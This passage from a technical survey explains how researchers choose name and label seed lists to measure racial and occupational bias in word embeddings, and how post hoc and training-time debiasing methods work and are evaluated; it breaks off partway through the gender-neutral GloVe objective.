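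Labels have a second weakness, which the phrases do not fix. They mostly capture the occasions on which writers think race is worth mentioning. An article about a Black accountant's work may never use the word "Black", in which case it adds nothing to the link between the label and the job. In *The Pile*, the four words most skewed towards the "black" phrases were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". The words near the phrases were negative on average for every racial group, and most negative for Black people. The researchers suggest that this reflects where such phrases appear, since news reports often describe a suspect as, for example, "an asian man".

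### What first names carry besides race

First names avoid that problem because they appear whether or not race is the topic. The best-known lists come from the original WEAT study, and *A World Full of Stereotypes?* (Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni, 2021) reprints them. Each list has nine male and nine female names. The European American list includes Brad, Greg, Emily and Sarah, and the African American list includes Darnell, Jamal, Lakisha and Latoya. The gender balance matters in a study of jobs because an all-male list would also pick up associations between men and work.

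Other differences between lists of names are harder to balance. Names also suggest a person's age, and *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) uses this to plot age-related words along a direction set by names from different centuries. If one group's list contains mostly older names, a link with "retired" or "intern" may reflect age more than race. Parents' income and education also influence what they name their children, so two lists that differ in race may also differ in class. Some names have other meanings. The African American list includes "Kenya", which is also a country, and "Ebony", which an embedding that ignores capital letters would mix with the wood.

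Rare names cause a different error. Skip-gram adjusts a vector a little each time the word appears, so a name that appears only a few times keeps much of its random starting position. Even a usable vector can reflect rarity more than attitudes. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) found that the association between Black names and unpleasant words predicted a region's anti-Black bias only through how often the names occurred in the text. Someone comparing only the embedding scores could mistake a difference in name frequency for a difference in hostility.

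### How Garg and colleagues chose 20 surnames

Surnames carry no gender in English and less information about age. Garg and colleagues used them because their distribution in the United States differs greatly between most ethnic groups. They started from a table of surnames and ethnicity compiled by the journalists Mona Chalabi and Andrew Flowers, and for each group they took two sets of candidates:

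- the 50 surnames with the highest percentage of holders from that group, among the 5,000 most common surnames in the country
- the 50 surnames with the largest number of holders from that group

They kept the 20 candidates that appeared most often, on average, in the historical texts used to train their embeddings for each decade. Each name also had to reach a minimum count in every period, so that the group vectors would be usable from the 1910s to the 1990s.

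The White list includes "harris", "nelson", "robinson" and "jackson". The Hispanic list includes "ruiz", "garcia" and "castro", and the Asian list includes "chen", "kim", "singh" and "hong". Choosing names by frequency helps avoid poor vectors, but it also favours words that are common for other reasons. "Castro" appears in many texts about Cuba, and "hong" is part of "Hong Kong". "Nguyen" is one of the most common Asian surnames in the United States today, but it is missing from the list, probably because it fell below the minimum count, as few Vietnamese people lived in the country for most of the period. Garg and colleagues describe the Asian list as primarily Chinese.

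The procedure failed for Black Americans. It gave almost the same surnames as for White Americans, and most people with those names were White. The difference in population size helps explain this. Suppose that 1% of Black Americans and 0.5% of White Americans have a certain surname. Black Americans are then twice as likely to have it, but because the country has about five White Americans for every Black American, only about 29% of the Black and White people with that name are Black. More distinctive surnames could still be among the first set of candidates, but the final step favours names that appear often in books, and those tend to be the ones both groups share. Garg and colleagues therefore left Black Americans out of the analysis.

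### A group whose names do not set it apart

Keeping both lists would have been worse than dropping one. If two lists of 20 surnames share 15 names, the shared names cancel when a researcher subtracts one group vector from the other, leaving a quarter of the difference between the averages of the five unshared names on each side. Every job would then score near zero, which would look like an absence of bias, and the small remaining scores would depend on five surnames per group.

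The overlap also affects the groups that stayed in the analysis. Many Black Americans are called Williams, Jackson or Robinson, and all three names are on the White list, so text about Black Americans helped to shape the vectors used as the White baseline. When Garg and colleagues compared the Hispanic scores with the census, for example, the White baseline came from surnames common among both White and Black Americans. This doesn't undermine the result for Hispanic workers, but the scores are a weaker measure of White Americans than their label suggests.

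First names can bring only some Black Americans back into the analysis, because a list with names such as Lakisha and Jamal represents only people with distinctively Black first names. Text about a Black engineer called Michael Johnson instead changes the vectors for "Michael" and "Johnson", which a researcher would probably put on the White list or leave out. If Black people in some occupations have distinctive names less often, scores based on the list will misrepresent the link between those occupations and Black Americans as a whole. A near-zero score for a group without distinctive names is no evidence that a language model treats its members neutrally, since the model can also infer race from an address, a college or a membership on a CV.

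### How far results shift with the seeds

Many researchers take their word lists from someone else. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement and traced where the words came from. Some papers used several sources.

| Source of the words | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The text under study | 7 | Unsuitable words get in unless someone checks the list |
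| Earlier research on bias | 7 | The words may be rarer, or mean something else, in the new text |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers may trust an established list without testing it |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 | The list may reflect their own social biases |
| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 | Earlier checks may not hold for a new kind of text |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes can enter the list |
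| Government population data | 2 | The data are mostly American and reduce groups to official categories |

The collection covers words for groups and words for traits or topics. One list of "unpleasant" words includes "jail", "poverty" and "cancer". With that list, a racial group could be linked to unpleasantness because of reporting on prisons or poverty, without any hostile description of the group. In one case, Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list a paper had used, and in several others they could not tell which list belonged to which experiment.

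To measure the effect of the seeds, they trained word2vec vectors on *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles, and reader reviews of romance books and of history and biography books. They repeated the training on 20 resampled versions of each collection. One of their measures, coherence, captures how well a pair of seed lists separates. To calculate it, they took the direction from one list's average vector to the other's, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and compared the two lists' average ranks. Coherence ranges from 0, when the average ranks are the same, to 1, when they are as far apart as possible.

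In the Wikipedia vectors, lists of Asian and Caucasian labels had a coherence of 0.910. Lists of Black and White surnames, both of which include names such as "harris" and "robinson", scored 0.050. The researchers showed no lower value for any published pair, and they link this one to the problem Garg and colleagues reported. Lists of Asian and Chinese surnames scored only 0.110, which suggests that the "Asian" list represents little more than Chinese Americans.

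Low coherence is a clear warning, because almost any two lists on different topics will separate when tested along a direction defined by those same lists. In the *New York Times* vectors, an artificial pair with "mile" and "yards" on one side and "example" and "instance" on the other scored 1.000 after rounding. A high value shows that two lists differ, but not how they differ. The Asian labels include "china" and the Caucasian labels include "america", so much of their 0.910 coherence may come from geography.

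The clearest example of the choice of words changing a bias score concerns gender. Antoniak and Mimno measured how similar six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The lists gave consistent results in the romance reviews but widely different ones in the history and biography reviews, so a researcher asking which genre portrays women more negatively could get different answers from different lists. For race, they tested whether the pairing of names in two lists matters, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' method uses matched pairs such as "he" and "she". Shuffling the gender pairs made the gender direction less distinct, but shuffling the names made no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who uses names, which have no natural pairing.

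The similarity between the two lists matters more. Among artificial lists, a single direction explained less of the variation between paired words when the two lists were more similar (correlation −0.67). Black and White names were more similar to each other than the words in two published lists of Black and White "roles" were, and a single direction explained less of the names' variation.

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt it from the description and a long correspondence with Antoniak. Most of the results held, including the very low coherence of the Black and White surnames. The link between similar lists and a poorly defined direction also appeared in the newspaper text, but it was nearly absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews. They could not test the Black and White lists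 in some collections because words were missing. The reproduction used the same texts and seed lists, so it confirms the calculations more than it extends them to new material.

There is also evidence that long lists give fairly stable results. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) removed a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the words from its lists and repeated the analysis 500 times. The results from long lists, such as first names popular among African Americans and among White Americans, changed little even when three quarters of the words were removed. Most of the embeddings in that study linked African American names with negative words.

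The two findings are compatible. Removing names at random shows how much a result depends on individual names, and with a long list it seems not to depend on them much. But random removal can't reveal a fault that most of the names share. If nearly all the Black names are rarer than the White ones, a random quarter of them will be rarer too. A better check is to replace the whole list with a different kind of name, such as first names instead of surnames, or names from a different generation.

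### Testing anchor words for race

An anchor word is a seed word that marks one end of a scale, such as a scale from Black to White. *Anchoring race* (2026) aims to choose these words by measurement rather than intuition. It applies statistical measures of quality and adaptability to several kinds of racial anchor in three embeddings, trained on Google News, South African news and Wikipedia. It also compares the resulting scales with human ratings, which are not used in measuring coherence.

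Names worked well for representing groups. The scale from sub-Saharan African names to European names was the most stable, carried over best between embeddings, and correlated most strongly with the human ratings. American names generalised less well, perhaps because distinctively Black American names are rare outside American text.

Still, the most stable anchors may not suit every purpose. A contrast between Nigerian and German names, for example, also reflects differences of continent, language and nationality. A job could lie near the African end because news reports from Africa often mention it. For a study of hiring in the United States, American names are closer to those on the CVs, even if their vectors are noisier. The human ratings make it less likely that the African–European scale measures only geography, but agreement on race in general does not show that the scale ranks occupations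 correctly.

Even good seed words may have limited success with race. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, compared embeddings with surveys and found a closer match for gender than for race. This may be because the seed words for race are worse, or because people's beliefs about race show up less directly in their writing.

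### When White is the unmarked norm

Writers tend to mention a characteristic when they think readers would not assume it. An American newspaper may call a Black judge "a Black judge" but a White judge just "a judge". Linguists call the assumed case unmarked. This habit creates a problem for any scale with a White end. The label "white" mostly appears when race is already the subject, while White names appear in all kinds of ordinary text, so a word may be close to White names partly because it is an ordinary word.

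Joseph and Morgan treat White as the default race, following psychological research on default categories, and compare other racial groups with it, which gives every group the same reference point. But if "lawyer" is closer to White names than to Black ones, the comparison doesn't show whether the vectors associate lawyers with White people in particular or with people whose race nobody mentioned.

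The norm may also be part of what researchers want to find. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) scored character traits by race and gender together and sorted them into four groups. In static English embeddings, they assigned 59% of the traits to White men and 5% to Black women. They interpret this as evidence that powerful groups dominate the language while others are nearly invisible in it. The same pattern could arise if the words for White people and for men occur in more varied contexts.

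One way to separate these explanations is to score words unrelated to people, such as "gravel" or "spoon". If these words also lean towards the White end, that lean comes from the scale, and a researcher can check whether a job leans further than they do. Chuthamsatid and colleagues found a lean towards the White list across most of the vocabulary, which shows how large this effect can be.

### Seed lists made for one country

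Word lists made for American groups do not fit groups in other countries, even when translated. For Sweden, Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni took common local names from the national statistics office. No list of popular names by origin existed, so they combined popular Afghan, Indian and Syrian names in proportion to each group's share of the population. For Italy, they also had official data on local names, but they took names of foreign origin from the most-clicked entries on a baby-name website. That list, which includes Kevin, Jennifer, William and Sharon, mainly reflects what parents are considering and is a poor guide to the names of migrants. "William" also appears on the local list for Sweden.

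The fastText vectors in that study handle rare names better than word2vec does because they use fragments of words as well as whole words. This helps when a group is small. A name's position may also depend partly on its spelling, so two names with similar endings could be close together even if different groups use them.

In *Detecting Bias and Intersectional Bias in Italian Word Embeddings and Language Models*, Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki (2025) drew on workshops in Italy about bias, AI and recruitment to design their tests. They focused on Romanians, the country's largest immigrant group, and South Asians. Each list had ten first names, such as Ionut and Ioana for Romanians and Rahul and Priyanka for South Asians. They used WEAT to compare how closely these names and Italian names were associated with eight high-skilled and eight low-skilled jobs. A positive effect size in the table means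 the minority names were closer to the low-skilled jobs.

| Italian model | Romanian names | South Asian names |
|---|---|---|
| fastText (static) | 1.48 (p = 0.0001) | 1.72 (p = 0.0001) |
| BERT | 0.99 (p = 0.011) | 1.37 (p = 0.0002) |
| GPT-2 | 0.63 (p = 0.085) | 1.15 (p = 0.0045) |

These are direct results on ethnicity and occupation that a translated American test would have missed, but they depend on short, debatable lists. "Craftsman" counts as high-skilled and "secretary" as low-skilled, and the Romanian names include Daniel and Diana, which are common in many countries. The published high-skilled list also has the English spelling "general" instead of the Italian "generale". When Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki gave BERT the same lists but measured how it filled in missing words, they found no significant bias against either group.

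A second experiment shows how much the choice of labels can affect the results. The researchers adapted Charlesworth and colleagues' method to Italian, using words such as "bianco", "italiano" and "europeo" for White people and "nero", "africano" and "etiope" for Black people. About 76% of occupations fell on the Black side in the fastText vectors, and about 99% did in BERT. When the researchers compared Italian labels with Romanian ones instead, only about 25% of occupations in fastText fell on the Romanian side.

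Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki found, unexpectedly, that most jobs leaned towards the Black labels. They suggest that Italian text mentions Black people too rarely to produce good vectors, and that the use of "nero" as a colour adds noise. The treatment of White people as the default may also contribute. Italian writers have little reason to call a baker "bianco", so the White labels could lie far from ordinary jobs even if most bakers in the text are White. If names were used instead of labels, the same default would tend to draw jobs towards the White side.

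### One label per person

All these lists assign each name or label to one group, as if race were a fixed property with a single value. Critics object that people also ascribe race to one another, on grounds such as history, culture and skin colour, and that the categories change with place and time. Someone may choose one category on a census form and another in conversation, and an employer reading their CV may assume a third.

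The surname lists show how this simplification can misrepresent people. Garg and colleagues count only non-Hispanic people as White or Asian, so a person who is both White and Hispanic is counted only as Hispanic. "Garcia" and "cruz" are on the Hispanic list, but many Filipino Americans also have these surnames. There is no list for people whose parents come from two different groups. Antoniak and Mimno warn that using names as a stand-in for race can distort results and entrench the categories, though they accept that researchers sometimes simplify to measure a bias that would otherwise go unexamined.

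This objection matters more for some uses than for others. Hiring software that compares CVs works from words such as an applicant's name, not from the applicant's identity, and a list of names tests how the vectors treat those words. For that purpose, whether the name Garcia lowers an applicant's score for "professor" matters more than whether everyone called Garcia is Hispanic. The objection matters more when the vectors are compared with the workforce, because the census counts people by the category they report. The comparison is only as good as the match between the names on a list and the people in that category.

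## Removing race from vectors that are already trained

The seed words used to detect a link between jobs and a racial group can also help to remove it. If names or labels show the directions in which groups differ, a program can remove the part of the vector for "housekeeper" or "professor" that lies along those directions and keep the rest. Researchers call this post hoc debiasing because it changes the vectors after training. Unlike methods that build neutrality into the training itself, it does not need the original text. Most versions are based on a method that Bolukbasi and colleagues designed for gender.

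### Hard debiasing, as designed for gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues start with "defining sets", small groups of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he". They subtract each set's average vector from its members' vectors, leaving only the differences between them. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the next at right angles to it, and so on. The first *k* directions form the bias subspace. For gender, one direction explained most of the variation among ten word pairs.

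The second step, neutralizing, removes this subspace from neutral words such as "nurse". If the directions *b*₁ to *b*ₖ have length 1, the part of a word's vector *w* that lies in the subspace is

$$w_B=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(w\cdot b_j)\,b_j$$

and the neutral word's new vector, rescaled to length 1, is

$$w'=\frac{w-w_B}{\lVert w-w_B\rVert}$$

The third step, equalizing, adjusts the group words. For a set such as "she" and "he", with average *μ*, each word's new vector is

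$$w'=\nu+\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;\frac{w_B-\mu_B}{\lVert w_B-\mu_B\rVert},\qquad \nu=\mu-\mu_B$$

Every word in the set gets the same component, *ν*, outside the subspace. Inside the subspace, the words keep their different directions but end up equally far from the centre. In this invented example, the gender direction is the first of three dimensions.

| Stage | nurse | she | he | Cosine of nurse with she | Cosine of nurse with he |
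|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | (−0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| After neutralizing | (0, 0.68, 0.73) | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | (−0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| After equalizing | (0, 0.68, 0.73) | (0.71, 0.70, 0) | (−0.71, 0.70, 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Neutralizing alone leaves "nurse" closer to "he" than to "she", because the two pronouns also differ in the second dimension. Equalizing corrects this, but only for words in the sets the researcher lists. This limits equalizing more for race than for gender, because names carry much of the racial information in text and have no natural pairs.

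Equalizing can also remove useful distinctions. For example, English speakers use "grandfather" as a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", but don't use "grandmother" that way. A language model that treats the two words alike would lose this difference.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested hard debiasing by generating 150 analogies for "she" and "he" from the embedding and asking crowd workers to judge them. Measuring the gender component of job titles again would have been uninformative, because neutralizing sets it to zero. A majority of the workers rated 19% of the analogies as stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6% afterwards. The vectors' scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies barely changed.

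The method also changed links between neutral words. Before debiasing, "receptionist" was among the jobs more closely linked to "softball" than to "football". By Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up the list and "receptionist" moved down. This experiment covered only gender, though similar indirect links exist for race.

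### From two groups to several

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the method to race and religion. Their main change is in the defining sets, which can now contain one word for each of several groups. They subtract each set's average *μᵢ* from its members, pool the results from all *n* sets, and take the first *k* principal components as the bias subspace:

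$$\mathrm{PCA}\left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\ \bigcup_{w\in D_i}\,(w-\mu_i)\right)$$

Neutralizing and equalizing then work as before.

A single set such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian" can give at most two directions. After the set's average is subtracted from each vector, the three vectors add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the other two and all three lie in a plane. A third direction would contain nothing that separates the groups. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fact when it compares only one group with each of the others. A set of *m* words gives at most *m* − 1 directions, but several sets together can give more because the differences between groups vary from set to set.

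If only one direction is kept, the equalizing formula has just two positions available, one on each side of the centre, so at least two of the three group words become identical vectors. With two directions, all three words can stay distinct while remaining equally close to every neutral word. Manzini and colleagues suggest choosing *k* by how much variation each component explains. They also point out that a subspace for several groups has no equivalent of the male and female ends of the gender direction. It gives the size of a word's racial component, but no simple scale from one group to another.

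### Soft debiasing and its trade-off

Hard debiasing deletes the whole bias component from neutral words. The soft version, which Bolukbasi and colleagues also introduced, looks for a single matrix *T* that transforms all the vectors while balancing two aims:

$$\min_T\ \lVert (TW)^{\top}(TW)-W^{\top}W\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\lVert (TN)^{\top}(TB)\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of *W* are the vectors for the whole vocabulary, those of *N* are the vectors for the neutral words, and those of *B* are the directions of the bias subspace. ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is small when the dot products between words stay close to their original values, which preserves the relationships between words. The second is small when the vectors for neutral words have only small components in the bias subspace. A larger *λ* removes more bias but allows more distortion of the original relationships.

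The same matrix applies to every word, so it also weakens the group component in words that are meant to have one. A strong setting could remove much of what distinguishes "latino" from "asian", which could make a search engine worse at finding pages about Latino history.

Both research teams set *λ* to 0.2. Bolukbasi and colleagues found soft debiasing less effective than hard debiasing for gender. On Manzini and colleagues' measure, soft debiasing did better than hard debiasing for race and gender but worse for religion.

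### The test on Reddit vectors

Manzini and colleagues trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States. To check for bias, they trained five embeddings on the same text and kept only the analogies that appeared in all five. One analogy paired "asian" with "laborer" and "black" with "landowner", and another paired "black" with "homeless" and "caucasian" with "servicemen".

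They then measured how far words for the groups were from stereotype words. For a list *T* of group words and several lists of stereotype words, *A*₁ to *A*ₘ, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MAC}=\frac{1}{|T|\,m}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A_j}\big(1-\cos(t,a)\big)$$

Manzini and colleagues call their measure mean average cosine similarity, but it averages cosine distances. A value of 1, which they treat as ideal, means that the vectors for the two kinds of words are at right angles on average.

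| Type of bias | Original vectors | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 (p = 0.03) | 0.985 (p = 0.00006) |
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

They also checked that the vectors remained useful for labelling parts of speech, grammatical phrases and names of people or places. When they swapped the hard-debiased race vectors into the existing models, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by about 0.012 for parts of speech and rose by 0.004 for phrases and 0.005 for names. They warn that many of these changes may not be statistically significant. Debiasing did little damage to basic language processing in these tests, which did not involve judgements about people or jobs.

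### How the average can improve while a gap remains

The rise in the race score doesn't by itself show that the gaps between groups shrank, because the score is an average over all the groups. Suppose "asian" is 0.80 from "laborer" and "black" is 0.90 from it. If debiasing changes these distances to 0.90 and 1.00, the average rises from 0.85 to 0.95, but "asian" is still 0.10 closer to "laborer" than "black" is. If both distances become 0.85 instead, the gap disappears but the average stays at 0.85.

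For vectors of length 1, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{MAC}=1-\bar t\cdot\bar a$$

where *t̄* is the average of all the group words and *ā* is the average of the stereotype lists' own averages. Differences between groups cancel out of *t̄*. Hard debiasing, by contrast, targets those differences and deliberately keeps most of what the group words have in common. The measure therefore mostly tracks something that the method was not designed to change.

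In an experiment on religion, hard debiasing changed one measure of bias much more than another. Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'*, applied it to word2vec vectors and used both mean average cosine distance and WEAT, which compares groups with each other. The WEAT score fell from 0.395 to 0.001, so the measured gap between religions almost vanished, but the average distance moved only from 0.882 to 0.890. Schlender and Spanakis suggest that the harsh removal may have introduced new bias, though the cancellation in the formula could explain the result without any new bias.

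Schröder and colleagues prove that the measure can fail to detect that all the neutral words lean towards one group, or that different words lean towards different groups. They advise against using it at all. The original race score of 0.892 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.11. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak plotted individual words and found that many of their neutral control words were more similar to the group words than that. They also object that the average treats a stereotype about one group as equally relevant to all the others.

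Manzini and colleagues took their racial stereotypes from research on varied subjects, including Asian Americans' careers, television portrayals of African Americans and racial profiling. A higher average could therefore come from "criminal" moving away from the group words while "engineer" stayed where it was. Their study shows that debiasing changed the racial associations of the mixed list, but not whether it changed those of the occupations. They also acknowledge that words with similar biases still cluster together after the bias component is removed.

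### Directions drawn from names

Sunipa Dev and Jeff Phillips, in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, replace labels with first names and use a simpler calculation. They take the direction from one group's average vector to the other's:

$$v=\frac{s-m}{\lVert s-m\rVert},\qquad w'=w-(w\cdot v)\,v$$

Here *s* and *m* are the two group vectors. The second formula removes the direction from every word in the vocabulary, including the names, so nobody has to decide which words are neutral.

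Averaging the names in each group works better than comparing names in pairs. If a researcher pairs Lakisha with Greg and Jamal with Emily, both pairs differ in race, but they differ in gender in opposite directions. If the gender difference is larger, principal component analysis will pick out gender as the main direction. Averaging each group first cancels the gender difference and leaves race. Schröder and colleagues note more generally that the first principal component can be misleading when words vary more within groups than between them.

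Dev and Phillips found that, in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the direction from European American to Hispanic names lay close to "latino" and "hispanic", which suggests that it captured ethnicity. It also lay close to "drugs" and "illegal". The words near the direction for African American names included slang terms for Black people.

They plotted several occupations along these directions. "Footballer" was closer to Hispanic names than to European American ones, and "maid" was more neutral for race than for gender. They conclude that lower-status associations probably lean towards the Hispanic and African American names, but a plot of a few selected jobs is weak evidence for that, and they don't show the same jobs plotted after debiasing.

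Removing the direction makes the two group vectors identical, so every job becomes equally distant from both. A test on the same names would succeed automatically, so Dev and Phillips found the direction with half of the names and tested on the other half, averaging over three splits. The WEAT effect size here measures how much more strongly European American names are associated with pleasant words than the comparison names are. It fell from 1.803 to 0.425 for African American names and from 1.461 to 0.480 for Hispanic names. This is good evidence that the direction carries over to other names of the same kind, though some of the association remains and the test did not include jobs.

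They did test occupations for gender, by ranking professions by similarity to male words and again by similarity to female words, then checking how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation was 0.798 in the original vectors, 0.917 after hard debiasing and 0.996 after they removed a gender direction from every word. They do not report the same test for racial groups, which would have come much closer to measuring occupational bias.

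### Removing one direction after another

A single projection may leave other directions that reveal the group. *Null It Out* (2020) describes iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the group from the vectors, removes whatever directions the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier until one does little better than guessing. The method can handle more than two groups, but each round removes more of the original vector. In experiments on gender, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference between the groups' averages, much like Dev and Phillips's method, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. The single projection also changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, but the iterative method got better WEAT scores.

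### Shrinking directions with a conceptor

Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, shrink many directions by different amounts instead of deleting a few. They put the vectors of *n* seed words into the columns of a matrix *Z* and calculate

$$C=\tfrac{1}{n}ZZ^{\top}\left(\tfrac{1}{n}ZZ^{\top}+\alpha^{-2}I\right)^{-1}$$

The matrix *C*, called a conceptor, keeps the directions in which the seed words are strong. Multiplying every word vector by *I* − *C*, the conceptor's negation, therefore weakens those directions. If the strength of a direction is *σ*, the share of it that survives is

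$$\frac{\alpha^{-2}}{\sigma+\alpha^{-2}}$$

The researcher sets *α*, and a larger value removes more of each direction. With *α* = 2, a direction of strength 0.75 keeps 25% of its size and one of strength 0.05 keeps 83%.

For race, Karve and colleagues tested how strongly European American and African American names were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words.

| Embedding | Effect size before | Effect size after |
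|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.35 | 0.69 (p = 0.01) |
| word2vec | −0.27 | −0.55 (p = 0.72) |
| fastText | 0.41 | −0.27 (p = 0.57) |
| ELMo | 1.37 | −0.45 (p = 0.20) |
| BERT | 0.92 | 0.36 (p = 0.61) |

In GloVe, the effect roughly halved but remained statistically significant. In word2vec, the effect was not significant initially, and it moved further from zero. ELMo and BERT produce contextual representations, so their vectors came from words in real sentences. The negative effects in fastText and ELMo mean that the association changed direction, but the p-values test the original direction and provide little evidence about whether the reversal is real. These results concern associations with pleasantness, so they do not show whether any job became less associated with a group.

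The calculation pools all the names without using their group labels, so it shrinks every feature that is strong among them, including gender and the features that all first names share, as well as race. This may explain why conceptors do so well on mean average cosine distance, because weakening everything the group words have in common raises that distance even if part of the gap between groups remains. When Schlender and Spanakis applied a conceptor to word2vec vectors for religion, the average distance rose from 0.882 to almost 1, far more than with hard debiasing, while the WEAT score fell only from 0.395 to 0.171.

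### A neural network in place of the matrix

*From Prejudice to Parity* (Rakshit, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies soft debiasing to word vectors from newer language models. Its method, DeepSoftDebias, keeps the two aims of soft debiasing but replaces the matrix with a small neural network, which can make more complex changes. The network has one to three blocks of layers, depending on the length of the vectors. For race, the paper builds the bias subspace by centring the vectors for "black", "caucasian" and "asian".

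The average distance for race rose from 0.252 to 0.937 in vectors from Llama 3 8B, and from 0.025 to 0.863 in vectors from RoBERTa. Ordinary soft debiasing raised RoBERTa's average only to 0.205. RoBERTa's starting value of 0.025 means that the group words and stereotype words had an average cosine of 0.975, so they all pointed in nearly the same direction. This is more likely because RoBERTa's raw vectors are crowded together in general than because the model is extremely racist, so much of the improvement probably came from spreading the vectors out.

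The earlier problem with occupations recurs in the word lists. Rakshit and colleagues' 15 racial stereotype words include the occupations "doctor", "engineer", "teacher", "manager" and "farmer", but also "criminal", "homeless" and "hillbilly", and the reported score combines the occupations with the other words.

The researchers also used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentences that test whether a model prefers stereotyped wording. A score of 50 means no overall preference. They highlighted race scores of 49.8 on StereoSet and 50.19 on CrowS-Pairs, but these come from different models, each chosen for its good result. Across all 16 models, the debiased vectors scored from 46.7 to 51.7 on StereoSet, but some remained far from balanced on CrowS-Pairs, where scores ranged from 38.2 to 63.2.

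Random choices would also produce a score near 50, so such a score can mean that the vectors contain too little information to choose a sentence. Results on other tasks make a general loss of meaning less likely. When the researchers used the race-debiased vectors to classify film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy usually changed by about two percentage points or less, though GPT-2's vectors lost more accuracy. The researchers compared averages of word vectors instead of running the language models on the sentences, so the scores describe the extracted vectors, not the text that Llama 3 or GPT-2 would write.

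## Training race-neutral vectors from seed lists

Training-time debiasing adds terms to the training objective so that neutral words pick up as little group information as possible, whereas post hoc methods have to undo associations the vectors already contain. The best-known example is a gender-neutral version of GloVe that sets aside part of each vector for gender. The same method could in principle produce a race-neutral embedding, but it needs changes to handle more than two groups.

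### The GloVe objective

GloVe learns from a large table of counts, in which the entry *X*ᵢⱼ records how often word *j* appears near word *i* across the whole text collection. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, choose the vectors that minimise

$$J_G=\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

The vector *w*ᵢ represents word *i* as a target, and *w̃*ⱼ represents word *j* as a neighbour. Training brings their dot product as close as possible to the logarithm of the count. The numbers *b*ᵢ and *b̃*ⱼ adjust for how common each word is, so the dot product doesn't have to reflect words appearing together often just because both are frequent.

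The function *f* weights each pair by its count, *x*. The weight is (*x*/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for higher counts. Because rare pairs are noisy, a pair that occurs once gets a weight of about 0.03. Pairs that never occur get a weight of zero and drop out of the sum, which removes 75% to 95% of the table.

Comparing two target words with the same neighbour shows what the vectors encode. If *P*ᵢₖ is the share of word *i*'s neighbours that are word *k*, a good fit means that

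$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot\tilde w_k\approx\log\frac{P_{ik}}{P_{jk}}$$

In a collection of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", so the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" lines up with the vector for "solid". For "fashion" the ratio was 0.96, so the difference is nearly at right angles to the vector for "fashion".

Suppose "housekeeper" is four times as likely to occur near "garcia" as near "nelson". To fit the counts perfectly, the difference between the two surname vectors must have a dot product of log 4, or about 1.39, with the neighbour vector for "housekeeper". In a race-neutral embedding, that dot product should be zero. Forcing it to zero makes the vectors fit the counts less well, unless they can encode the 1.39 somewhere else.

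### Gender-neutral GloVe

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, provide such a place. They split each vector into two parts:

$$w=[\,w^{(a)};\,w^{(g)}\,]$$

The reserved part, *w*⁽ᵍ⁾, is a single coordinate meant to hold gender information. The ordinary part, *w*⁽ᵃ⁾, contains all the other coordinates and is meant to be free of gender information.

Zhao and colleagues also sort the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words, using the definitions in WordNet, a dictionary database. "Waitress" is female by definition, whereas "doctor" is neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a trained classifier for this step, and any word it misclassified was handled wrongly in later steps. Zhao and colleagues avoid the classifier but still depend on what the dictionary includes.

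The full objective adds two losses to the ordinary GloVe one:

$$J=J_G+\lambda_d J_D+\lambda_e J_E$$

*J_D* drives the male and female seed words apart on the reserved coordinate:

$$J_D=-\left\lVert\sum_{w\in\Omega_M}w^{(g)}-\sum_{w\in\Omega_F}w^{(g)}\right\rVert_1$$

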